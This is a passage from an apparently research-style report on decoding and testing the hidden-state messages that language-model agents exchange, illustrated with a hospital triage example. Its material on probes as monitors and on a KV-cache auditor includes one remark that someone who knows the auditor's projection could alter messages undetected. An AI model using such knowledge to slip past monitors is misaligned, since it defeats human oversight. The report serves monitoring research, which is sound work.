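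Jiang tested this on small models that track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After one direction was removed, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the three tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed, which would normally suggest that they didn't use the information. When Jiang removed up to 100 of 128 directions, they lost 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. On the third task, removing 100 random directions also badly damaged performance, so Jiang compared the effects of removing 32. Removing the information completely is harder in larger models. With vectors of 768 numbers, removing up to 256 directions brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

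### Damage to other information

Removing the probe's direction can also erase information about a feature correlated with urgency, if the probe uses that feature. Take the probe that weights urgency and length equally, and suppose the scheduler ignores urgency but gives people with long complaints a longer slot. Removing the probe's direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). These long and short complaints now have the same vector, so the scheduler's bookings change, and the hospital wrongly concludes that the scheduler uses urgency.

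Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers trained not to use a given property. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never". Repeatedly removing negation from its representations should not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers used the removed property.

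Comparing with random directions doesn't solve this, because a random direction in a long vector is unlikely to affect the companion much. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the model back the correct label, retrain its output layer, and check whether accuracy recovers. But this control is weakest when urgency and length are strongly correlated, which is also when the problem is worst, because the urgency label then helps the scheduler guess the length. The hospital could instead train probes for length, topic and department, and check that they work as well after removal as before.

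### Adding the direction

The opposite test is to push a routine message towards urgency by adding a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αw, and see whether the appointment is moved earlier. This test has the same problem with properties that accompany urgency. In the example with the direction (3, −1), adding half of it to the routine message (1, 1) gives (2.5, 0.5), which scores 7 and counts as urgent. But the first number, which tracks length, has also risen from 1 to 2.5, so a change in the booking could be due to either urgency or length.

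A large α can also produce a vector unlike any the scheduler normally receives, and we may then learn little from the scheduler's response about how it handles ordinary messages. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) showing that such an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a normally dormant pathway. Swapping in a whole message from another case at least keeps the vector realistic.

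*Legible Failures* (2026) studies models that attach information in a prompt to the wrong entity. A program shifted a model's activations toward a probe's prediction only when that prediction disagreed with the model's answer. Answers became more accurate in all eight models tested. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the models use the information the probe detects, though it doesn't show that they normally rely on exactly the direction along which the program shifted their activations.

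### Better probes and less targeted removal

The most accurate probe for a property may be a poor guide to what the model uses. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied language models finding paths through small tree diagrams. Their probes predicted a node's depth in the tree and the distance between two nodes. To prevent overfitting, they first used PCA to reduce the hidden states to k components.

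When Dawes and colleagues increased k, the number of components, from 10 to 50, the probes improved substantially. But removing the directions that these better probes found changed the model's output scores much less. They suggest that the extra components mix task-relevant structure with noise, and they used 10 in their main experiments. On maths word problems, removing the probe directions lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 33.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. For another model, the drops were 5.5 and 2.8 points. Dawes and colleagues didn't test adding a direction.

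Jiang found a similar mismatch between layers. In Pythia-160M, a small language model fine-tuned to track nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. If the hospital chooses a layer or a number of components by probe accuracy alone, it may get a good detector but remove directions that the scheduler hardly uses.

### Probes as cheap monitors

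Kumar and colleagues regard probes as fundamentally unreliable for deciding whether a model uses a concept, and expect other probe-based removal methods to fail in similar ways. Their argument is a weaker objection to using probes as monitors, because a monitor only has to predict which messages are urgent and can be useful even if the scheduler ignores urgency. Simple probes also need very little compute, as Řeháček and colleagues' throughput figures suggest. In the example with 10,000 messages, the probe would flag 585, and a slower model or a nurse could read only those complaints. The hospital would avoid about 94% of the reading but miss 10 urgent cases.

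A monitor that relies on something correlated with its target, rather than on the target itself, can fail suddenly when conditions change. Recent tests disagree about how often this happens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. *Legible Failures* reports more encouraging results for a probe that was trained once and left unchanged. On all six models, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference, by an average of 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two of these changes at once, it was better on five of the six. But these were controlled changes to one artificial task, so the Gemini result is probably closer to what an operator would face.

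Varied training data helps somewhat. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on additional styles of text improved by about 0.06 on styles they hadn't seen, in both models the experiment covered. The hospital's training pairs could include short and long complaints, several forms and different instructions to the triage agent. The hospital should also rerun its labelled pairs whenever it updates the agent, since the new version may represent urgency in a different direction.

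## What decoding studies have found in messages between agents

Few researchers have trained classifiers on the messages that language-model agents send each other. Mou and colleagues describe their PCA map of HyLaT's vectors as probing, but PCA doesn't involve training a probe. Researchers who do try to decode messages can usually extract some information, often with near-perfect accuracy. They have more difficulty telling whether that information is there because the agents communicate or would be in the hidden states of any language model given the same prompts.

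### A system of four agents

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, analyses four agents that pass each other hidden states while they solve maths problems, multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks. According to its abstract, a linear classifier can tell almost perfectly which task a hidden state comes from, and the role of the agent that produced it can also be recovered with near-perfect accuracy.

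The result for tasks isn't surprising because the prompts differ in vocabulary and format, as with the datasets on HyLaT's map. To learn what a message conveys about a particular problem, researchers would have to predict something that varies within a task, such as the planner's choice of method.

Roles are probably easy to recover for a similar reason, since agents in such systems usually have different instructions. A single model given the four role prompts in turn, with no input from other agents, might produce states that are just as easy to tell apart. The role is also of little use to the receiver if the order of the agents is fixed. If a critic always receives its messages from the planner, a signal identifying the sender as the planner adds no information. An inspector could still use that signal to detect a message from the wrong agent.

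The abstract also reports that the vast majority of the representation space is effectively unused. One common measure of how many directions a set of vectors occupies is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

where the λs are the variances along the PCA directions. If vectors of 2,560 numbers have a variance of 9 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others, the ratio is about 10.6. But a low ratio doesn't mean that the other 2,550 directions are empty, since a property such as urgency can be readable in a low-variance direction. The ratio also depends on the inputs, and three benchmarks cover only a small part of what a language model can represent.

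The finding about correctness is the most informative because it comes with a single-agent baseline. The hidden states contain information about whether the answer is correct, and this information peaks in the middle layers. The paper found that the signal is equally present in single agents, and concludes that it comes from the base model rather than from collaboration. A correctness probe with a high AUROC on the four-agent system, say 0.80, would therefore not show that the agents tell each other how well the work is going. A plausible reason for the signal is that hard questions look different from easy ones, and that a model's hidden states reflect its uncertainty.

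This conclusion seems right, but it is narrower than it may sound. The receiver could still use a signal that the sender would have computed anyway, as the hospital's scheduler could use a word that the triage agent copied. Zhang and Emu therefore treat whether information is encoded and whether the receiver uses it as separate questions. Equal scores also don't prove that the signals are the same. To check, one could train a probe on the single agent and apply it unchanged to the four-agent system.

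Finally, the agents are highly redundant with one another, despite their distinct roles. Vectors can differ by role and still carry the same information about the question. Suppose the planner's vector for each question is (c, 1) and the critic's is (c, −1), where c depends on the question. The second number always differs by role, but the critic's vector can be calculated from the planner's. Some redundancy is inevitable if all the agents get the same question, and a chain like LatentMAS adds more because each agent passes on its predecessors' cache.

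The paper concludes that the apparent richness of latent communication reflects the geometry of the base model. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, also from ICML 2026, supports this view. Replacing the matrix that prepares hidden states for re-entry with an identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged, caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy on any of three benchmarks. This conflicts with the gains of 2.3% to 5.3% that Zou and colleagues reported for their matrix. Removing the transfer between agents altogether did no harm on maths and science, so a probe might decode plenty from messages that the system doesn't need for those tasks. On programming, agents that exchanged hidden states beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did substantially better still.

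### Agents that learned to communicate

Pretrained language models already have representations before they communicate, so it is hard to know what communication adds. This is less of a problem in earlier work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers train small networks from scratch to complete a task together, and the agents develop their own vector messages during training. The researchers also control the simulated environment, so they know what each agent could see and get exact labels without extra work.

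Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, trained two agents to find coloured cylinders in realistic indoor scenes. The navigator could move, saw through a camera and knew the colour of the next goal. The oracle couldn't move but had a map of all the goals and the navigator's position. In one version, each message was two numbers, so the researchers could plot each number against the goal colour without training a probe. The navigator's messages differed by colour and were similar for similar colours, such as red and pink. The researchers also found that some of the oracle's messages had meanings like "goal is behind you".

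With three goals to find, the navigator reached 26% of them without communication, 28% when random vectors replaced the messages, and 63% with the learned messages. A single agent with direct access to the map reached 70%. The learned messages clearly helped, probably in part by conveying the goal's colour, since the oracle has no other obvious way to learn which goal is next.

In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) probed messages from agents trained with their method, CACL. It trains agents to send similar messages at nearby moments of the same episode and different messages in different episodes. In the task they probed, three agents search a grid for a goal, and each sees only the 3 × 3 squares around itself. One probe predicted whether the sender could see the goal. The other predicted which of five regions of the grid the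 goal was in, using only messages from agents that could see it.

They compared CACL with three other ways of training messages. DIAL passes training signals from receiver to sender through the message, positive listening encourages receivers to act differently on different messages, and autoencoding trains each sender to produce messages from which its own observation can be reconstructed. Symmetry in the table is the average cosine similarity between the messages different agents send when given the same observations.

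| Training method | Goal visible or not | Region of the goal (chance is 20%) | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 99.45% | 68.15% | 0.50 |
| Positive listening | 98.87% | 78.31% | 0.49 |
| Autoencoding | 99.75% | 76.14% | 0.85 |
| CACL | 97.75% | 91.28% | 0.92 |

All four kinds of message show whether the sender sees the goal. The region is harder to predict because the sender has to convert what it sees around itself into a place on the grid, and CACL's messages were much better for this. CACL agents also reached the goal fastest. The probe was a two-layer network like the one the agents use to process each other's messages, a sensible choice because it can find roughly what a receiver could.

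However, Lo and colleagues randomly split the messages into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and the messages came from only 30 episodes per method. If the goal stays in place during an episode, a probe can learn to identify which episode a message came from and predict the goal location it learned from that episode's training messages. CACL would benefit most from this because it trains messages from the same episode to resemble each other. Some of its 13-point lead over the next best method may come from the split. Testing the probe on messages from new episodes would show whether it does.

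Some developers train messages to be decodable. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) train their larger model's sender with an auxiliary classifier that has to recover the relevant label from the message, so a successful probe for that label would only confirm that the training worked. They get better evidence by replacing messages.

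### Does text lose what vectors keep?

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared three channels between agents: text, ordinary hidden states, and hidden states that a sparse autoencoder had compressed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For a vector u, it computes

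z = TopK(W_enc u) and û = W_dec z

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction û as close to u as possible. A vector might become 2.0 times entry 17 plus 0.5 times entry 304. Researchers call these entries features and try to interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A probe identified the concept in a message with 80.4% accuracy from text and 99.4% accuracy from the sparse channel, which was 28 times smaller than the ordinary hidden states. Wenzel presents this as part of the evidence that agents lose information when they communicate by text.

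The gap could also come from how the two channels were probed. A probe needs vectors, so researchers have to convert the text into vectors first, and the result depends on how they do it. Řeháček and colleagues' urgency probes varied widely in accuracy with the instruction given to the embedding model. The hidden state also has an advantage if the labels describe the sender's input, because it reflects that input directly, while the text contains only what the sender wrote. If the triage agent writes "Cardiology, today", a poor text encoder might miss urgency that a nurse would see. A fairer comparison would have people or a capable language model label the texts, or would probe the receiver's hidden states at the same layer after each kind of message. If these readers labeled 99% of the texts correctly, the 19-point gap would be due to the probing.

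Wenzel also measured which features survive when an agent turns its state into text and another model processes that text. This process removed 88% of them and introduced different ones. We can't judge how significant that loss is without knowing how many features survive an ordinary paraphrase. If two sentences with the same meaning also share only about 12% of their features, the loss reflects a change of wording.

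The task results suggest this is close to what happened. On tasks about concepts in several languages, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and adding latent features to text didn't help. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form. The extra information the probe found in the vectors therefore gave the receiver no measurable advantage, although Wenzel notes that more demanding tasks might reveal one.

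Wenzel also used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto another's. After alignment between Llama and Mistral, the nearest vector was the right counterpart 92% of the time, but performance fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. A hospital might therefore be able to keep its urgency probe when it changes the triage agent's model, if it aligns the vectors first.

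### Sparse features in messages about images

In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the messages of Vision Wormhole, a system that lets different image-and-text models exchange vectors. Every message has 1,026 positions of 512 numbers each, whatever its content. According to the system's documentation, the meaning is concentrated in 18 positions: 16 "semantic" ones, one "global" and one "style".

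The autoencoder had 4,096 features but used only 50 of them. The number stayed near 50 in shorter training runs with dictionaries as small as 64 features. With four features per position, a message took up 16 KB instead of 2,052 KB, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks barely changed, from 49.85% to 49.77%. Some individual benchmarks changed more. One programming benchmark fell from 39.63% to 35.98%, while an easy science benchmark rose from 75.46% to 78.96%. Each figure comes from a single run.

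So these messages are very compressible, but the sparse autoencoder may account for little of the compression. Wu and Zhu note that the 18 informative positions alone, stored at half the precision, would take up 18 KB. They also warn that the 50 features may not be a vocabulary that the agents share. Repeated positions, vectors that occupy few directions or a failure in training could also produce a count of 50. The heavy overlap between tasks doesn't show that the features have general meanings either. On average, two tasks shared 91% of their combined features, but with so few features and hundreds of messages in most tasks, nearly every feature is likely to appear in each task.

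They then removed the style position's features from 50 messages and decoded the result. The reconstruction error rose about 28-fold, while the error at the semantic positions didn't change. Both results were nearly inevitable, because the original error was so small that deleting any informative position would make it jump, and the autoencoder handles each position separately, so a deletion at one can't affect the others. Wu and Zhu never passed the altered messages to the receiver, so, as they acknowledge, the test shows an effect on the reconstruction but not on the receiver's behaviour.

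### Translation by situation

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, so researchers have long wanted to translate vector messages into words. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) addressed this problem for agents that had developed their own messages. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but no such pairs exist for these messages. Even when a person and an agent communicate in the same situation, they may have different goals.

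One definition it considers is that a message means whatever a listener can infer from it about the sender's situation, given what the listener already knows. The translation is then the phrase that would lead a listener to the most similar inference. Suppose the triage agent sends a message in a set of cases where 70% are heart problems, 20% are breathing problems and 10% are something else. People say "heart trouble" in cases split 75%, 5% and 20%, and "emergency" in cases split 35%, 35% and 30%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the message is about 0.16 for "heart trouble" and 0.26 for "emergency", so the method would choose "heart trouble".

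This ties the translation to observable situations instead of a reader's intuition. But it always returns the best available phrase, even if none fits well. It also requires an estimate of when the agent sends each message. That is simple if a few messages recur, but a hidden state of 2,560 numbers almost never recurs, so someone has to train a model to generalise from similar ones. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) automates the search for recurring patterns in agents' messages, but it is designed for languages made of discrete symbols.

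### Language models that describe vectors

Newer methods use a language model to translate vectors into words. Patchscopes, which requires no training, inserts a vector into a model's processing of another prompt and lets the model continue in words. LatentQA trains a decoder to answer questions about vectors, so an inspector could ask "Is this case urgent?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that models trained this way, called Activation Oracles, have recovered secret information that researchers had put into a model by fine-tuning.

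The latest variant is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses a vector and reconstructs it, but an English description takes the place of the code. It works like this:

1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the vector where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description.

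2. The reconstructor, a second copy, reads the description and tries to reproduce the original vector.

3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to get closer to the original.

With vectors scaled to the same length, the reward is

−2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstruction. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.2. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, training was unstable from plain copies, so both networks first learn from summaries that another language model, Claude, wrote of the text leading up to each vector.

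The descriptions can reveal things that are hard to get from the text directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight vectors from the text than when given the text itself. If the same holds for messages between agents, a triage message might reveal a patient's native language to anyone with a good verbaliser, even if the scheduler never uses that information.

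These tests used vectors inside one model, and applying the methods to messages takes some work. The Qwen3-8B autoencoder takes a single hidden state from layer 24, so it would need new training to handle a last-layer message or a KV cache. Small updates to the sender are less of a problem, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder works almost as well on a lightly fine-tuned version of its model.

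### Checking that the words come from the vector

A fluent description can be wrong, and even a correct one may be a guess, because the verbaliser is a language model that can use its own knowledge to predict what a patient's message is likely to contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses evidence that some explanations draw on the verbaliser rather than on the model under study.

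A simple way to check whether a description came from the message is to replace the vector with zeros or with the vector from another case. If the description stays the same, it didn't come from the message. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to a small GPT-2 model that reasons in latent vectors. The reader had to pick the model's eventual answer from four options, so chance accuracy was 25%. A LatentQA decoder was right 76.8% of the time, but a reader trained on zeros got 35.9%, because some options look more like answers than others. About 41 points of the decoder's accuracy therefore depended on the vectors, rather than the full 52 points by which it beat chance. Patchscopes without training scored 24.5%.

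An inspector's question can also supply information that should come from the vector. If the inspector asks whether the chest pain is new, the decoder can mention chest pain even if the vector doesn't encode it. To avoid this, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct a text from the vector without seeing any question, and a separate model to answer questions from that text alone.

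Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, since a made-up description should give a poor reconstruction. This check works better for a vector's broad content than for its details. A reconstruction can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original and still get urgency wrong if urgency accounts for only 1% of the variance. The network that writes the descriptions also trains together with the one that reconstructs the vectors, so they could come to rely on odd phrasings that help reconstruction but mislead people. The hospital could change "urgent" to "routine" in a description and check whether the reconstructed vector shifts in the direction from real urgent messages to real routine ones.

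When a written version of the same reasoning exists, one can compare the vectors with that instead. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe a procedure for single models that would also work for a planner's latent steps and a written plan. They average the few latent vectors that roughly correspond to each written step, take the hidden state at the end of that step, and compare the two across many problems with a score called linear CKA:

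CKA = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ × ‖CᵀC‖)

Z holds the latent averages and C the written-step vectors, with one problem per row and column means subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the problems have the same arrangement in both sets, apart from rotation and overall scale. The study also trains a linear map to predict the written-step vector from the latent one. It then runs the latent vectors through the model's output layer to see whether the layer produces words from the written step.

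Their baselines for the last two tests are weak, though. They compare the linear map with making no change, and the words with random guessing. A map that always predicted the average written step might do fairly well, and so might always guessing a common word. As with the LatentMAS map, the better baseline for agents is the written plan for a different question of the same type.

### Reading facts from a KV cache

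Wang and colleagues also applied their own reader to messages between agents. The reader is a small transformer that scores a fixed set of possible answers instead of writing text. On the GPT-2 task it was 76.1% accurate, about the same as LatentQA, with 648 times less computation. Another test was to classify whether a given number appeared in the reference solution. The reader scored 76.2%, while linear probes scored 50.1%, about chance. A linear probe adds up evidence from the vector and from the number separately, so it can't detect whether the two match.

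For messages, they built an artificial relay between two Qwen3-4B agents. The sender gets some public and some private information, passes a KV cache to the receiver and publishes a statement. An auditor then checks whether the cache agrees with the statement:

1. A program takes the keys and values from four layers, averages them over groups of tokens (the last eight tokens stay separate), and projects each result down to 512 numbers.

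2. The reader answers several factual questions from this compressed message. The expected answers follow from the public information and the statement.

3. The program averages the log probabilities that the reader gives to the expected answers, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

With 99 messages known to be clean and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among those messages. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average, provided that new clean messages resemble the old ones. At this threshold, the audit caught 93.1% of substituted messages.

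This is the most practical decoding result so far for messages between language-model agents, because it checks particular facts and has a known error rate. But the facts were synthetic, and the auditor must know which questions to ask. The auditor also misses any change to a message that the compression discards. For example, if a message is (3, 5) and the projection keeps only the first number, changing the 5 to −5 doesn't affect the auditor's score, but the receiver still gets both numbers. Wang and colleagues show that any linear compression of this kind discards some changes, so someone who knew the projection could alter the message without the auditor detecting it.

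## Replacing the message to test whether the receiver uses it

A researcher can test directly whether the receiver uses a message by running the receiver on the same case with different messages and comparing its answers. Work on small networks that learn to communicate showed the need for this test before language-model agents exchanged vectors. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found pairs of agents in which one agent's messages clearly depended on what it was about to do, but the other agent almost entirely ignored them.

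### Informative messages that have no effect

The agents played games in which each picked an action, and a payoff table gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The researchers drew a new table for every round. Before acting, the agents exchanged messages, each a single symbol from a small set.

To measure how informative the messages were, Lowe and colleagues used the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

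Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

This score is 0 if the two are unrelated. In games with two actions per agent, it was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so the messages couldn't help anyone. The score was still 0.198.

The messages were informative because each network computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer. That layer has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained output layer for messages reflects some of those differences (a score of 0.171). When the researchers gave the agents separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell to 0.028. Messages between language-model agents could easily have the same problem, because the sender's hidden states mainly serve its own predictions.

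The researchers also changed the messages and measured the effect on the other agent's choice of action. Their score for this effect was within 2% of its minimum, which means no effect, in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The messages were of little use to the receiving agent because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the payoff table alone.

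Lowe and colleagues call the two properties positive signalling (the message depends on what the sender observes or does) and positive listening (the message changes the receiver's behaviour). Positive signalling is close to what this report calls "encoded". Positive listening is a weaker condition than "used", because it only requires that some message has a different effect from a vector of zeros. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter definitions.

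### Choosing the replacement

The hospital can replace the triage agent's message just before it reaches the scheduling agent, while keeping everything about the scheduling agent fixed, including its prompt and the calendar. The hospital can use each replacement to answer a different question.

| What the scheduler gets instead of the matched message | What the comparison with the matched message shows |
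|---|---|
| No message | The total effect of having the message |
| A mismatched message, about another patient | Whether it matters that the message is about this patient |
| Zeros in the message's positions | The effect of removing the content but keeping the positions, mixed with the effect of an unfamiliar input |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | Whether the scheduler needs a well-formed message |
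| A message that the scheduler generates itself, with equal computation | Whether a separate sender adds anything |
| A triage message from a prompt with irrelevant facts in place of the relevant ones | The value of those facts |

The mismatched message is the most useful of these because it is a normal message that belongs to another patient. If the hospital shuffles the messages so that no patient keeps their own (a derangement), the scheduler gets the same set of messages in both conditions. Any difference in the bookings must then come from how the messages are paired with patients. The test also doesn't depend on a probe having found the right direction, whereas editing along a probed direction does.

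Removing the message is less informative than replacing it. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are very sensitive to unusual inputs, so setting a message to zero may make them fail even if the message never contained anything useful. Blocking attention to the message can cause similar failures.

With three of the conditions, we can split the total effect on accuracy into two parts:

(matched − none) = (mismatched − none) + (matched − mismatched)

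Suppose the scheduler gets 80 of 100 bookings right with matched messages, 72 with mismatched ones and 60 with none. Of the 20 additional correct bookings, 12 come from having any triage message and 8 from having the right one. The 12 could come from something all triage messages share, such as a hint about the format of a booking, or just from the extra positions.

If the scheduler instead gets only 50 right with mismatched messages, the same total of 20 splits into −10 and 30. The scheduler clearly responds to the content, but most people would misread the 30 as the benefit of the message. Part of the 30 is the harm done by a misleading message, so reporting all three accuracies helps.

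### Splitting the effect in LatentMAS

Zhang and Emu applied this approach to LatentMAS, which passes KV caches along a chain of agents. They define five measures:

- **Positive signalling** is the information in the message about whether the sender's own answer is correct.
- **Positive listening** is the change in the receiver's predictions between the matched message and none.
- **Causal influence of communication** is the change in its predictions between the matched and a mismatched message.
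- **Content-attributable gain** is the difference in accuracy between the matched and a mismatched message.
- **Self-substitution gap** is the difference in accuracy between the matched message and one the receiver generated itself.

They measure changes in predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For example, if the receiver gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with one message, and 0.2 and 0.8 with another, the divergence is about 0.19.

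Zhang and Emu report no result for positive signalling, so we cannot directly compare what a classifier can read from these messages with what the receiver does with them. They report the following effects on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Matched − none | Mismatched − none | Matched − mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
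| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, ARC-Challenge multiple-choice science questions and MATH-500 competition maths. On GSM8K, the split suggests that receiving any message lowers the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, and that the right content makes up for most of the loss. Someone who compared only the model's accuracy with and without messages would miss this and conclude that messages hardly matter. On MATH-500, more than half of the accuracy gain from messages remains when the message is about a different problem.

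The samples are small, with one to three runs per question. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, the 10-point gain is 4 questions out of 40. With the 4B model, the 95% intervals exclude zero for both components on GSM8K and for the content effect on MATH-500 (0.42 to 12.50). The evidence for the other content effects is weaker. On GSM8K, both components change sign between the two models, which could be chance.

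On GSM8K with the 4B model, the receiver scored 2 points higher with a message it generated itself than with the sender's, though the interval includes zero. The right content seems to help there, but the receiver could apparently have produced it without the sender.

On MATH-500 with the 8B model, the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10 points (interval 2.50 to 20.00). The figures imply that a message about a different problem also beat the receiver's own, by about 8 points, so most of the sender's advantage didn't come from information about the problem at hand.

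Changes in the receiver's predictions were also a poor guide to changes in accuracy. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed a large change in the first predicted token without a gain in accuracy, while some runs on MATH-500 gained accuracy without a large change in that token. The hospital should therefore measure changes in the bookings, not only in the scheduler's first word.

### When the receiver needs private facts

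If mismatched messages don't lower the receiver's performance, either the messages don't carry the relevant content or the receiver doesn't need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) separates these explanations by also testing a task the receiver can't solve alone.

In this task, the sender's prompt pairs four made-up names with four made-up signal words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver's prompt gives one signal word and asks which of the four names goes with it. A program generates new random strings for each question, so the receiver can't know the answer from its training.

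With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's prompt contained pairs irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell to 23% to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give. Accuracy with matched messages was also nearly perfect for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4, and 84% to 86% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

Mismatched messages lowered accuracy to about 11%, well below chance, because the receiver followed them. In about 64% of cases it picked the option that was correct for the question the message came from, compared with 21% to 23% when the message was irrelevant. This is strong evidence that the receiver uses the message, since the wrong message produced a specific wrong answer.

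Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the pairs written into a paragraph of ordinary sentences, and the receiver again got every question right with matched messages. When they put the relevant pairs in the receiver's own prompt as text, its accuracy was 100% whichever message it got, even a mismatched one. The same receiver can therefore depend completely on a message in one situation and be unaffected by it in another.

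### Equivalence testing on ordinary benchmarks

On most benchmarks, every agent in LatentMAS gets the question, so the sender has no private facts to pass on. If the sender's reasoning still helps the receiver, a mismatched message should lower accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found almost no such drop, but an ordinary significance test can't establish that two conditions are equivalent, because a real difference may fail to reach significance when the sample is too small.

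Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference at or below the negative margin and the other to rule out a difference at or above the positive margin. If both are ruled out, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies in between. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

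For example, Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B five times on the same 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The differences in accuracy between matched and mismatched messages were 1.2, −2.0, 2.4, −1.0 and 1.4 points. Their average is 0.4 and their standard deviation about 1.83. For five runs, the 90% interval is

0.4 ± 2.13 × 1.83/√5

or about −1.3 to 2.1. The margin was 2.8 points, so the two kinds of message count as equivalent. All seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model passed, after a correction for running several tests. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage for matched messages either, but its results narrowly missed the threshold for equivalence after correction.

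Cheng and colleagues chose the margin before looking at the results, taking it from the average gain of 2.8% that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS over its text-based counterpart. The margin is fairly generous, since Zou and colleagues' gains on these benchmarks and models range from −1.6 to 2.3 points. A content effect as large as a typical reported gain might therefore pass as negligible. All seven intervals would also fit within a margin of 2.3 points, but only two would fit within 1 point.

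The intervals also reflect only randomness in the receiver's answers, because all runs used the same 500 questions. Some of these questions came from public training sets, so the models may have memorised them and needed less help. This explanation is less likely because matched messages did 0.64 points worse than mismatched ones in a repeat of the GSM8K test with Qwen3-8B on official test questions.

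### Why zeros give the wrong impression

Cheng and colleagues' other conditions show how much a conclusion can depend on what replaces the message. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Model and benchmark | No message | Zeros | Mismatched | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
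| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
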